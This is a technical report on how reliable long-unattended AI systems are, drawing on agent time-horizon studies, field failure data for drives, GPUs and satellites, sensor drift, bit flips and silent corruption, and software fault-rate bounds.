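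The data could not show which formula was right at such high levels of reliability. Hamilton found that METR's formula fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve but gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. In a March analysis, METR (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, and those two did about equally well. One of the researchers behind the measure had warned in a January note for METR (2026) that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the existing tasks. Estimating one would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

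A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a job, which would be encouraging for anyone planning to leave one unattended. It could also result from frailty. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

METR's results show this kind of mixture. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

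### What the success curve can't show

Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that the success curve alone can't settle the question. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty that multiplies its hazard throughout, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. Mixing difficulties can make the overall curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks, but never steeper. The fitted Weibull shape parameter, k, is therefore only a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulties, the fitted k was 0.53.

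Running the agent on each task more than once gives the missing information, if the runs are independent. For a task of difficulty Z, the chance of success is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The chance of succeeding twice is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks doesn't change this relationship. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), agents should succeed twice on one-hour tasks as often as they succeed once on two-hour tasks. The matching task length is four hours if k is 0.5 and about 85 minutes if k is 2.

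Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the estimates for some leading models pointed to a rising one. In the older data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which reduces the risk that a shared technical problem made the runs agree. In the newer data, they did so for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models clearly had a rising hazard. Human times for the other tasks are estimates, so the apparent rise may partly come from how METR measured task length.

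A more basic difficulty is that calling k the shape of the hazard within a task assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length and the result is usually just success or failure at the end. As long as success falls with length, one can draw a single survival curve through the results, whatever happened early in the long tasks.

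### Four experiments on long and short tasks

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments and registered the main checks in advance. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the current value by the next number on one list and added the next number on the other. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so Zhao could compare the same steps in both. In each experiment, Zhao used 100 new problems and ran the model eight times on each version.

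In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there. When the problem continued to step 48, it got those 24 steps right in 573 runs. In the next two experiments, with the same model, the gap was between 9 and 14 percentage points. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the problem continued to step 96.

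Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and its error rate fell back to about that of a short problem.

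Zhao also compared the two halves of the same run, which requires no assumption about tasks of different lengths. In all four experiments, the hazard built up faster in the second half than in the first on at least some problems. The models therefore did not become safer as they went on with this kind of arithmetic. The experiments cover only one artificial task and two open models, so they don't show what happens when a stronger agent works for days on a software project. But they show that steps a model can normally handle may become harder when they are part of a longer job.

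### From hours of human work to years of service

All these studies plot results against how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent has been running. METR's January note warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A Weibull shape parameter fitted to task lengths therefore can't be used in a formula for calendar age. With 1% failures in the first year, using k = 0.6 this way would give a forecast of about 6% in 20 years, instead of the 18% implied by a constant rate, without any evidence that the station's failure rate falls.

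Even human working time is an uneven scale for measuring how difficult tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

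Many unattended systems repeat short tasks, and METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours attempts a different task every day for 20 years, and each task would take a person ten minutes. If the tasks resemble METR's and conditions never change, a constant hazard implies about 21 failures in 7,300 tasks, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 186. Both curves have the same 50% horizon, so the owner can learn little from the horizon about how many failures to expect.

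If the agent repeats the same job every day, neither average is a good guide. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others, and a station's daily job could belong to either group. The builders can learn more by running that job many times than from a score averaged over other tasks. Repeated runs would give them a failure rate per run under the conditions at deployment, but not under those of later years.

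Other systems perform something closer to a single task lasting years, such as managing a limited supply of fuel, and there is almost no data on such tasks to extrapolate from. In March 2026, none of METR's roughly 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours. In its January note, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because nobody has defined whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work for three years alone or would need regular feedback from a manager. The rapid growth of time horizons doesn't help, because it comes from newer models replacing older ones, and an unattended system keeps the model it started with.

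Zhao's result with the second half of the problem suggests, as a precaution, dividing long work into short tasks and starting each with a clean prompt. An agent whose memory grows does the opposite, since it has more and more text to search. But Zhao supplied the correct value at the halfway point. An unattended system needs to check its intermediate results automatically, or it may start the next task from a wrong one.

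## How do processors, storage and sensors fail as they age?

A frozen model stays the same for twenty years, but the hardware it runs on ages. Long records exist for drives, processors and satellites, but nearly all of them come from machines that people monitored and repaired, so they are better evidence of how parts fail than of how long a system would last unattended.

Designers usually expect mechanical and chemical parts to wear out and chips to fail at random. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a model of computing in space, often gives batteries, bearings, capacitors and pumps a rising failure rate. It allows a nearly constant rate for sudden chip faults after the early failures. Field data match this expectation for some machines and contradict it for others.

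### Hard drives

The cloud storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its hard drives since 2013. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares failure rates by drive age as they stood at three dates:

| Year of analysis | Highest annual failure rate | Age of the drives at that peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13.73% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | 14.24% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | 4.25% | 10 years 3 months |

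Backblaze reports an annual failure rate of 1.36% for its whole fleet of drives in 2025. Drives have probably improved, but the company also buys different drives now and retires some that still work. A retired drive isn't counted as a failure, even if it would soon have worn out.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) fits failure curves to 504,624 drives, which had 31,881 failures in two million drive-years. Early failures dominate for about four and a half months. After that, the failure rate rises gently with age (Weibull shape k = 1.57), so a drive twice as old as another is about one and a half times as likely to fail in the next month.

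Only 2% of the two million drive-years come from drives older than eight years, and 147 drive-years come from drives older than ten. At a failure rate of 4.25% a year, 147 drive-years would produce about six failures, so the 2025 peak in the table is probably based on a handful of failed drives.

The choice of drive matters more than the exact shape of the failure-rate curve. Among models with at least 500 drive-years, the failure rate at a given age varies by a factor of about 95. The builders of an unattended system would probably install recent hardware, which has the shortest history. Amer and Long predicted failures for drive models with no history, using only facts such as manufacturer and capacity. They expected 769 failures, and 126 occurred. Most of the error came from two models in one year.

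Forecasts of hard drive survival quickly become less certain over longer periods. For one 12-terabyte Seagate drive, four sets of assumptions that fit the past data give five-year survival rates between 90% and 94%, but fifteen-year rates between 52% and 79%. The lowest fifteen-year estimate assumes that the fleet's failure rate has no further downward trend, while the highest assumes that an earlier decline resumes and continues indefinitely. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because the drives got older as the years passed, so the effects of age and calendar date can't be separated. If the lowest survival curve continues to follow the same shape, only about a third of these drives would last 20 years.

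Drives of the same model can also fail in large numbers at around the same time. In 2012, 2.7% of drives of one 3-terabyte Seagate model failed, followed by 5.4% in 2013 and 47.2% in 2014. Age alone doesn't explain the jump, because drives between one and two years old failed at a rate of 6 per 100 drive-years in the second quarter of 2013 and 61 per 100 in the third quarter of 2014. Amer and Long couldn't identify the cause, since the records contain no lot numbers or firmware versions.

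Smaller swings from year to year are common. When Amer and Long's model didn't account for good and bad years, forecast ranges meant to contain 95% of the annual failure counts contained 44%. Accounting for them raised the figure to 92%. An owner of 100 identical stations should therefore expect failures to cluster in bad years, even if the estimated average rate is right.

### A defect that took years to appear

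The Titan supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models. In its first two years, one GPU failed every seven days, or about 0.28% of the GPUs a year, compared with the one failure a day its operators had projected (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018, *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*).

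Failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, when Titan had been in service for three and a half years, it was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. That was 84 times the early rate and equivalent to losing 23% of its GPUs a year.

The manufacturer had used the wrong kind of resistor on the circuit board, though the GPU chips themselves were sound, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Silver sulphide slowly formed on the resistor until the circuit broke, and a GPU with current present could fail this way even when idle. A station that sleeps most of the day would be exposed to this defect whenever its board had power, however few images it processed.

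*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. By the time Titan shut down in 2019, 4,220 of them (22%) had failed, whereas the early failure rate would have implied about 2%. More would probably have failed if the operators had not replaced many GPUs as a precaution.

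Min and colleagues fitted Weibull curves to two types of GPU failure: loss of contact with the rest of the machine, and memory errors too large to correct. Their estimates imply a shape parameter k of about 5 for loss of contact and about 7 for the main group of memory errors. At k = 7, the failure rate doubles each time a GPU's age increases by 12%.

Two years of operation gave about 37,000 GPU-years of exposure. That is six times the 6,000 unit-years needed, under the zero-failure bound, to support an estimate of a 99% chance of lasting 20 years, but all of it came from GPUs too young to show the defect.

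Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability closely followed how the GPUs were cooled. GPUs near the top of a cabinet, where the air was warmer, tended to fail sooner. A test in a cool laboratory could therefore miss a defect that appears within a few years in a hot enclosure.

Titan kept running because people repaired it. By July 2017 they had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, even though NVIDIA had stopped making that model and had to find or manufacture more.

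### Newer processors

Records for newer GPUs include many devices but span short periods. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 67.77 million device-hours on 10,693 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in three supercomputers, an average of less than nine months per GPU.

The most detailed comparison is *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 newer H100s for 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 10 years of running, and an A100 about once in 32 years. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory. If its error rate stayed constant, an H100 running continuously for 20 years would have about two such errors.

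Other parts improved. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta, found frequent errors in the GPU system processor, a small controller on each GPU. A node with A100s or the related A40s had a controller error about every 82 days, and all 36 jobs that encountered one failed. The H100 nodes had three such errors in 146 days, or about one per node every 20 years, though an estimate from only three events is very rough.

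Most of these errors don't destroy the GPU. The node works again after someone resets it, so an unattended system would need a circuit to reset it automatically. Even on a staffed supercomputer, a memory error on one GPU persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. That GPU produced 99% of all errors of that type, so a fleet average would be too low for the faulty GPU and too high for the rest.

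None of these records can rule out a defect like Titan's. The A100 study ended when the GPUs had been in operation for less than two and a half years, about a year before the age when Titan's failures peaked.

### Satellites and Voyager

Nobody can replace a part on most satellites, so they are closer to unattended systems. Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and Satellite Subsystems Reliability*, analysed 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008 and fitted a Weibull curve with k = 0.45 and a scale of 2,607 years. On that curve, 97% of satellites survive their first year and 91% survive fifteen years, so about 30% of the losses over fifteen years occur in the first year.

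The failure rate may fall because the frailest satellites fail first, even if no satellite becomes more reliable with age. Ground controllers also switch to backup units and send new software throughout a satellite's life. And satellite builders pay for duplicated, radiation-resistant parts that a roadside camera wouldn't have.

The three records imply very different futures for a fleet that loses 1% of its units in the first year:

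| Record | Units | Longest observation | Fitted k | Failures by year 20, if 1% fail in year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,584 | about 18 years | 0.45 | 4% |
| Backblaze drives, after early failures | 504,624 | 13 years | 1.57 | 67% |
| Titan GPUs, lost contact | 19,319 | almost 7 years | about 5 | nearly 100% |

The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, are the usual example of electronics that work for decades, but they aren't unattended systems, because engineers have kept them going by remote repair. Voyager 2 lost its main radio receiver in 1978, and its backup can't follow changes in frequency, so engineers must work out the right frequency for each transmission. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced this to a failed memory chip and moved the affected software to other parts of the memory, which restored readable data in April 2024.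 Without that repair, Voyager 1 would have stopped being useful after 46 years.

### Handbook predictions

When engineers have no field data for a design, they often estimate its failure rate by adding up published rates for its parts. The best-known source is MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook last revised in 1995. For each part, the engineer multiplies a base failure rate by factors for temperature, quality and environment. The method treats the total as constant over time.

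*Reliability Growth* (US National Academies, 2015) collects comparisons of the handbook's predicted times between failures with observed ones, which sometimes differed by a factor of more than 100. It argues that the handbook's method ignores the physical causes of failure and many design and manufacturing defects, and that its data are too old for modern parts. A constant failure rate also leaves out wear-out.

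On Titan, such an error went in both directions. The projection of one failure a day was seven times too high at first and twelve times too low at the peak. Adding up the failure rates of correctly specified parts would have left out a resistor that shouldn't have been there. For hard drives, Amer and Long tested a bathtub curve with fixed constants that storage researchers often use in simulations, and it predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

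A handbook can still help a designer see which parts contribute most to the total failure rate, but little evidence supports treating its result as an upper limit on failures over twenty years.

### How a sensor ages

A processor usually either works or stops. A sensor can go on delivering plausible numbers that are less and less accurate. For a simple sensor, the reading can be written as

reading = gain × true value + offset + noise

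Each term can change with age:

- If the offset drifts, every reading shifts by the same amount. A gas sensor may show a little gas in clean air.
- If the gain drifts, the error grows with the quantity measured. A microphone that loses sensitivity makes loud sounds seem quieter by more than it does faint ones.
- If noise increases, individual readings scatter more widely, although their average may still be right.

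Averaging many readings reduces random noise but leaves an offset or gain error untouched. The same error then affects every input the model receives.

Cameras also develop defective pixels. A dead pixel stays dark, and a "hot" one appears bright whatever the scene. Glenn Chapman and colleagues at Simon Fraser University tracked ordinary digital cameras over several years and found that hot pixels accumulate at a roughly steady rate. They attribute most of them to cosmic rays. Software can fill in a known bad pixel from its neighbours, but in an unattended camera it must also detect new ones without human help. Dust, algae or scratches on the lens affect larger areas of the image, reducing contrast and blurring edges. Rain may wash away some of the dirt, so image quality can recover temporarily before declining again.

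Chemical sensors can also be poisoned. One common type of methane detector burns the gas on a heated catalyst and measures the extra heat. Vapours from silicone sealants leave a deposit on the catalyst, so methane no longer burns there. The detector then gives the reading for clean air, even during a leak.

### A calibration error of 0.3%

A small change in a sensor can reverse a model's answer. Suppose a leak detector compares the pressure at two points on a pipeline. In normal operation the upstream sensor reads 60.0 bar and the downstream sensor 59.6, because friction causes a drop of 0.4 bar. A small leak increases the drop to 0.6 bar. The model has learned to estimate the probability of a leak from the drop d as

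P(leak) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.5)))

and raises an alarm when the probability exceeds 50%, which happens when d is above 0.5 bar. For the small leak the probability is 73%, and the alarm sounds.

If the upstream sensor's gain falls by 0.3%, it reads 59.82 bar instead of 60.0. During the leak, the pressure drop then appears to be 0.42 bar, the model's estimated probability of a leak falls to 31%, and the detector reports no leak. The model hasn't changed, and both pressure readings look reasonable.

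If the gain falls by 0.05% a year, the detector starts missing this leak after about three years and four months. In a six-month test, the error would reach only 0.015 bar, and the detector would still catch the leak.

The direction of the drift also matters. If the gain rises by 0.3%, normal operation looks like a drop of 0.58 bar, and the alarm sounds all day. That is also a failure, but an owner who receives the messages will notice it.

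Extra noise makes a single reading more likely to miss the small leak. With an accurate gain, the leak is 0.1 bar above the threshold. If random error in d has a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, a single reading misses the leak 2% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles, it misses the leak 16% of the time. A detector can reduce the effect of noise by averaging many readings, but averaging doesn't correct the gain error.

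### Experiments with drifting and damaged sensors

*Chemical Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using Classifier Ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012) describes the classic experiment on sensor drift and machine learning. Over 36 months, the researchers exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases and collected 13,910 measurements, which they divided into ten chronological batches. A classifier had to identify the gas from the readings.

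Zhang and Zhang (2015) compared methods on the same measurements in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-Nose Systems*. A standard classifier trained only on the first batch correctly identified about 74% of the gases in the second batch and about 34% in the last. Random guessing among the six gases would get about 17% right. Accuracy was lower in some middle batches than in the last one. The mix of gases and concentrations also varied between batches, so drift may not account for the whole loss of accuracy.

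Vergara and colleagues reduced the loss by combining classifiers trained at different times and giving more weight to those that suited recent data. This method requires new measurements of known gases, which an unattended system could obtain only if its builders left it a supply of reference gas. Contamination also built up while the sensors were switched off for five months before the last batch, so switching a sensor off doesn't necessarily preserve it.

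Researchers mostly simulate damage to cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied 27 types of disturbance to driving data, including noise, bad weather and misaligned sensors. Models that relied only on cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. This favours giving a station that has to last two kinds of sensor rather than two identical ones, which would probably age alike.

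Such benchmarks measure how much a given amount of damage reduces accuracy. They don't measure how long a real lens would take to reach that amount of damage, so a forecast also needs ageing data for the sensor and the site.

### Bit flips and silent data corruption

A computer can also corrupt good data after the sensor has delivered it. In memory, a particle strike or a weak cell can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, which usually let it repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If more bits are wrong, the error may go undetected. For *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, NVIDIA researchers used neutron beams to study memory errors and designed codes that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the usual scheme. Many small, cheap computers have no error correction in their main memory.

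*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) found that about 1.3% of machines in Google's data centres had an uncorrectable memory error each year, and that the rate of correctable errors rose markedly after 10 to 18 months of use. The memory it studied is several generations old, so its rates are mainly of historical interest.

Error correction in memory doesn't help when the processor calculates wrongly. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google finds a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Such a core may get only one type of instruction wrong, and some cores become faulty long after installation. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Meta found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one in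 a thousand. One of them calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size, treated the file as empty, and lost data without reporting an error.

These figures are shares of machines found faulty, not annual failure rates, and they include only faults that the companies' tests can trigger. Multiplying them by twenty therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of failures over twenty years.

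In a neural network, the damage depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit number, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which has no visible effect. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other value in the layer. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Sanghyun Hong and colleagues found that most of the image classifiers they tested had at least one weight where flipping a single bit made the model lose over 90% of its accuracy. They estimated that a large model could lose more than 10% of its accuracy if the most damaging bit flipped in any one of 40% to 50% of its weights.

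A random bit flip is much less dangerous than the worst possible flip. If only the highest exponent bit is critical, and only in about half the weights, roughly one random flip in 70 does serious damage. Storing weights as 8-bit integers reduces the danger further, because a flip can change a weight by at most about half the integer range.

The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. An error in an intermediate result normally affects one output, but an error in a stored weight affects every output until the system reloads the model. A system that runs for years without restarting could therefore accumulate damaged weights, unless it regularly compares them with a protected copy.

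### Stopped, or running and wrong

For the owner, the main difference between these faults is whether the system stops and whether it can recover by restarting:

| Fault | Usual effect | Does a restart help? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken circuit on a processor board | Stops | No |
| Failed drive with no second copy | Stops when it needs the data | No |
| Error in the GPU's controller | Stops | Usually |
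| Memory error that the hardware detects | Stops the current task | Usually |
| Undetected flip in a stored weight | Keeps running, sometimes wrong | Yes, if the stored copy is intact |
| Faulty processor core | Keeps running, wrong on some calculations | No |
| Drifted, dirty or poisoned sensor | Keeps running, increasingly wrong | No |

Published counts contain far more faults that stop a machine than faults that silently corrupt data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs at Meta. It attributes 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory and six to silent data corruption. Six events in about 2,400 GPU-years is one per 400 GPU-years, but that rate includes only corruption that engineers noticed while watching an expensive training run.

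A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when it stops responding, can deal with many of the faults in the first group. It cannot detect a poisoned methane detector, because the computer still responds on time and reports no leak each day.

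## What does old software that nobody changes tell us?

Program code doesn't wear out, so a program given the same inputs and starting state will do exactly what it did years earlier. Software that has worked for years still sometimes fails, because it receives a rare input for the first time, a counter reaches its limit, memory runs out, or an outside service it needs shuts down. All of these can happen to an unattended AI system, since it relies on ordinary software to read its sensors, pass the data to the model and send out the results.

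### Faults that show themselves once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of the faults behind customers' failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. The reports came from 1975 to 1980, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. Adams estimated how long a single customer would have to use a product, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce his results, with these averages for the nine products:

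| Average wait for one customer (years) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A company with enough customers can observe such long waits. If it has 10,000 customers, a fault that each would hit once every 5,000 years on average causes two failures a year. The distribution was almost the same for all nine products.

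A program can contain many faults and still be reliable, because most faults very rarely cause failures. Littlewood (2005) estimated in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* that Windows XP had more than a million faults, although Windows by then ran about ten times as long between failures as Windows 95 and 98 had.

The same distribution is less reassuring for a system that has to run unattended. Suppose a program for a monitoring station starts with 100 faults spread like those at IBM, and any of them can disable the station. Together they cause 0.84 failures per year of use. The builders test the program for 100 unit-years and correct every fault that causes a failure. On average they remove 19 faults and cut the failure rate by 88%, to 0.10 a year. The other 81 faults remain, and the chance that none of them causes a failure in the next 20 years is only about 13%. These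 figures assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can look for a fault that would normally cause a failure once in 5,000 years and trigger it at will.

Leaving software alone avoids the new faults that fixes can introduce. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to mistakes programmers had made while fixing earlier failures. But an unattended system also misses the improvement that fixes usually bring. A recommended practice from IEEE, the engineering association, cites a large operating system that took four years to stabilise after its first release, as its developers removed the faults that showed up in use.

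The IBM Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter, ran 63,000 lines of code on three processors. According to Cobb and Mills, who were promoting the methods its programmers had used, it had millions of users over more than six years, and nobody ever reported a software failure. This record is encouraging, but a typewriter has a small, fixed set of keys, and people switch it off when they go home. A pipeline monitoring station has a wider range of inputs and isn't restarted every day.

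### A limit based on the number of faults

Builders can't know how often an undiscovered fault will cause a failure. But *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) explains that if they know how many faults a program contains, they can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate after testing.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a constant rate λ, and testers correct it as soon as it shows itself. The chance that it stays hidden through a test of length T is exp(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test is therefore

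λ exp(−λT)

A frequent fault contributes little because the testers almost certainly find it, and a very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever strikes. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. For a program with N faults, the limits add up:

expected failure rate after testing ≤ N/(eT)

With ten faults and 50 unit-years of testing, the limit N/(eT) is about 0.07 failures a year. The zero-failure bound for the same amount of testing is 0.06, but it applies only if nothing failed. N/(eT) also applies to a test with failures, as long as the testers fixed what caused them.

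The formula limits the average failure rate, so a particular program may fail more often than the limit. If a program has one fault with the worst possible failure rate, the testers have a 63% chance of removing that fault. If they don't, the program's failure rate stays at 1/T, about 2.7 times the limit.

For most programs the limit is too pessimistic, because it assumes every fault has the worst possible failure rate. The 100 faults in the IBM example have a limit of 0.37 failures a year after 100 unit-years, against an expected rate of 0.10. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) argue in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that real failure rates spread over many orders of magnitude. A program reaches a particular line only after a series of branches, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of taking each branch.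 This makes the distribution of failure rates roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For complex software, assuming this distribution makes the limit two or three times lower.

### Twenty years without a correction

The owner of an unattended system mainly wants to know whether a fault will strike at all during its service. To do so, the fault must stay hidden during the test and then cause a failure within the service time t. The probability of both is

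exp(−λT) × (1 − exp(−λt))

In their 2002 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield find the rate that makes this probability as high as possible, λ = ln(1 + t/T)/t. Substituting it gives the worst case for one fault:

t/(T + t) × (T/(T + t))^(T/t)

If the system runs for as long as its builders tested it, this is ½ × ½, or 25%. If it runs ten times as long, it is 0.909 × 0.787, or about 72%. The calculation covers only the first failure, so it doesn't matter that nobody would correct the fault afterwards. With several faults, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each one.

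| Service time compared with test time | Worst-case chance of failure, one fault | Two faults | Five faults | 10% chance that there is one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.5% | 6.9% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Equal | 25% | 44% | 76% | 2.5% |
| 10 times | 72% | 92% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99.7% | nearly 100% | 9.5% |

The last column never rises above 10%, however long the system runs, so a good argument that software is probably free of dangerous faults would be worth more than almost any amount of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield admit that such arguments are hard to construct. They suggest testing as though the program had one fault, even if the builders strongly believe it has none.

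If builders test one copy of a program for six months and then leave it running for 20 years, a single fault has up to an 89% chance of stopping it, because the program runs 40 times as long as its test. If they test 100 copies for six months, the test times add up to a T of 50 unit-years, because all the copies have the same faults. The maximum chance of failure then falls to 12% with one fault, but is still 73% with ten. After 6,000 unit-years of testing, the program could start with up to eight faults and still have a 99% chance of lasting 20 years.

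These results assume that testers notice every failure and correct its cause, that a correction doesn't affect the other faults, that no two faults cause the same failure, and that each fault's rate stays constant. If testers need an average of d failures to correct a fault, T/d replaces T in the formulas. Adams's finding about faulty fixes goes against the second assumption. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy over twenty years, because a fault's rate depends on the inputs.

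Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* gives a small example of how much a change in use can matter. A program runs a ten-line block and then one of two ten-line branches. In testing, 99% of cases take the first branch. If half the cases in service take the second, the limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If the tests had used both branches equally, the limit would have stayed the same on average, however the use changed.

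This complicates the usual advice to make tests resemble expected use. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that such tests are 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as tests meant to cover every path through the program. The advice is good if the use stays the same, but Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, found that the kinds of event that triggered faults in a large operating system changed over the two years after its release. Builders who expect conditions to change should also test the code that runs least often.

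### How many faults does a neural network have?

For the ordinary code around a model, builders can roughly estimate N, the number of faults, from the number of lines. Ladkin says good practice yields less than one defect per thousand lines and cites one project that achieved 0.04. A 20,000-line program would therefore contain up to 20 faults at the first density and about one at the second. After 50 unit-years of testing, the worst-case chance of a failure within 20 years is about 93% with 20 faults and about 10% at the lower density.

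It is much less clear what to count in a trained model. A programmer can correct a fault by changing particular lines, but no particular weight makes a model misread a snow-covered pipe. One could instead count groups of inputs that the model gets wrong for the same reason, such as snow or glare, but the total would depend on how finely someone divided them. Counting ten kinds of glare instead of one would make that part of the limit ten times higher for the same model. There may also be many tiny groups that nobody has noticed.

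Correcting one "fault" in the model may also change the others, because retraining it on snowy images can alter its answers on clear ones. The N/(eT) limit is therefore useful for the surrounding code, but evidence about the model has to come from other tests, such as running it on large samples of representative inputs.

### Clocks and counters

Some faults don't cause failures at a constant rate, because they depend on how long the system has run or on the date. Such a fault can't cause a failure before the critical moment, and then every copy may fail at once.

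In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The US Congress's audit office investigated, and its summary, *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992), attributes the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the clock error as 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, or about one part in a million. At that rate, the clock would be off by ten minutes after 20 years without a restart.

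The designers had expected the Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one location. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the system lost accuracy after running continuously for eight hours, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*. The Army modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the missile struck.

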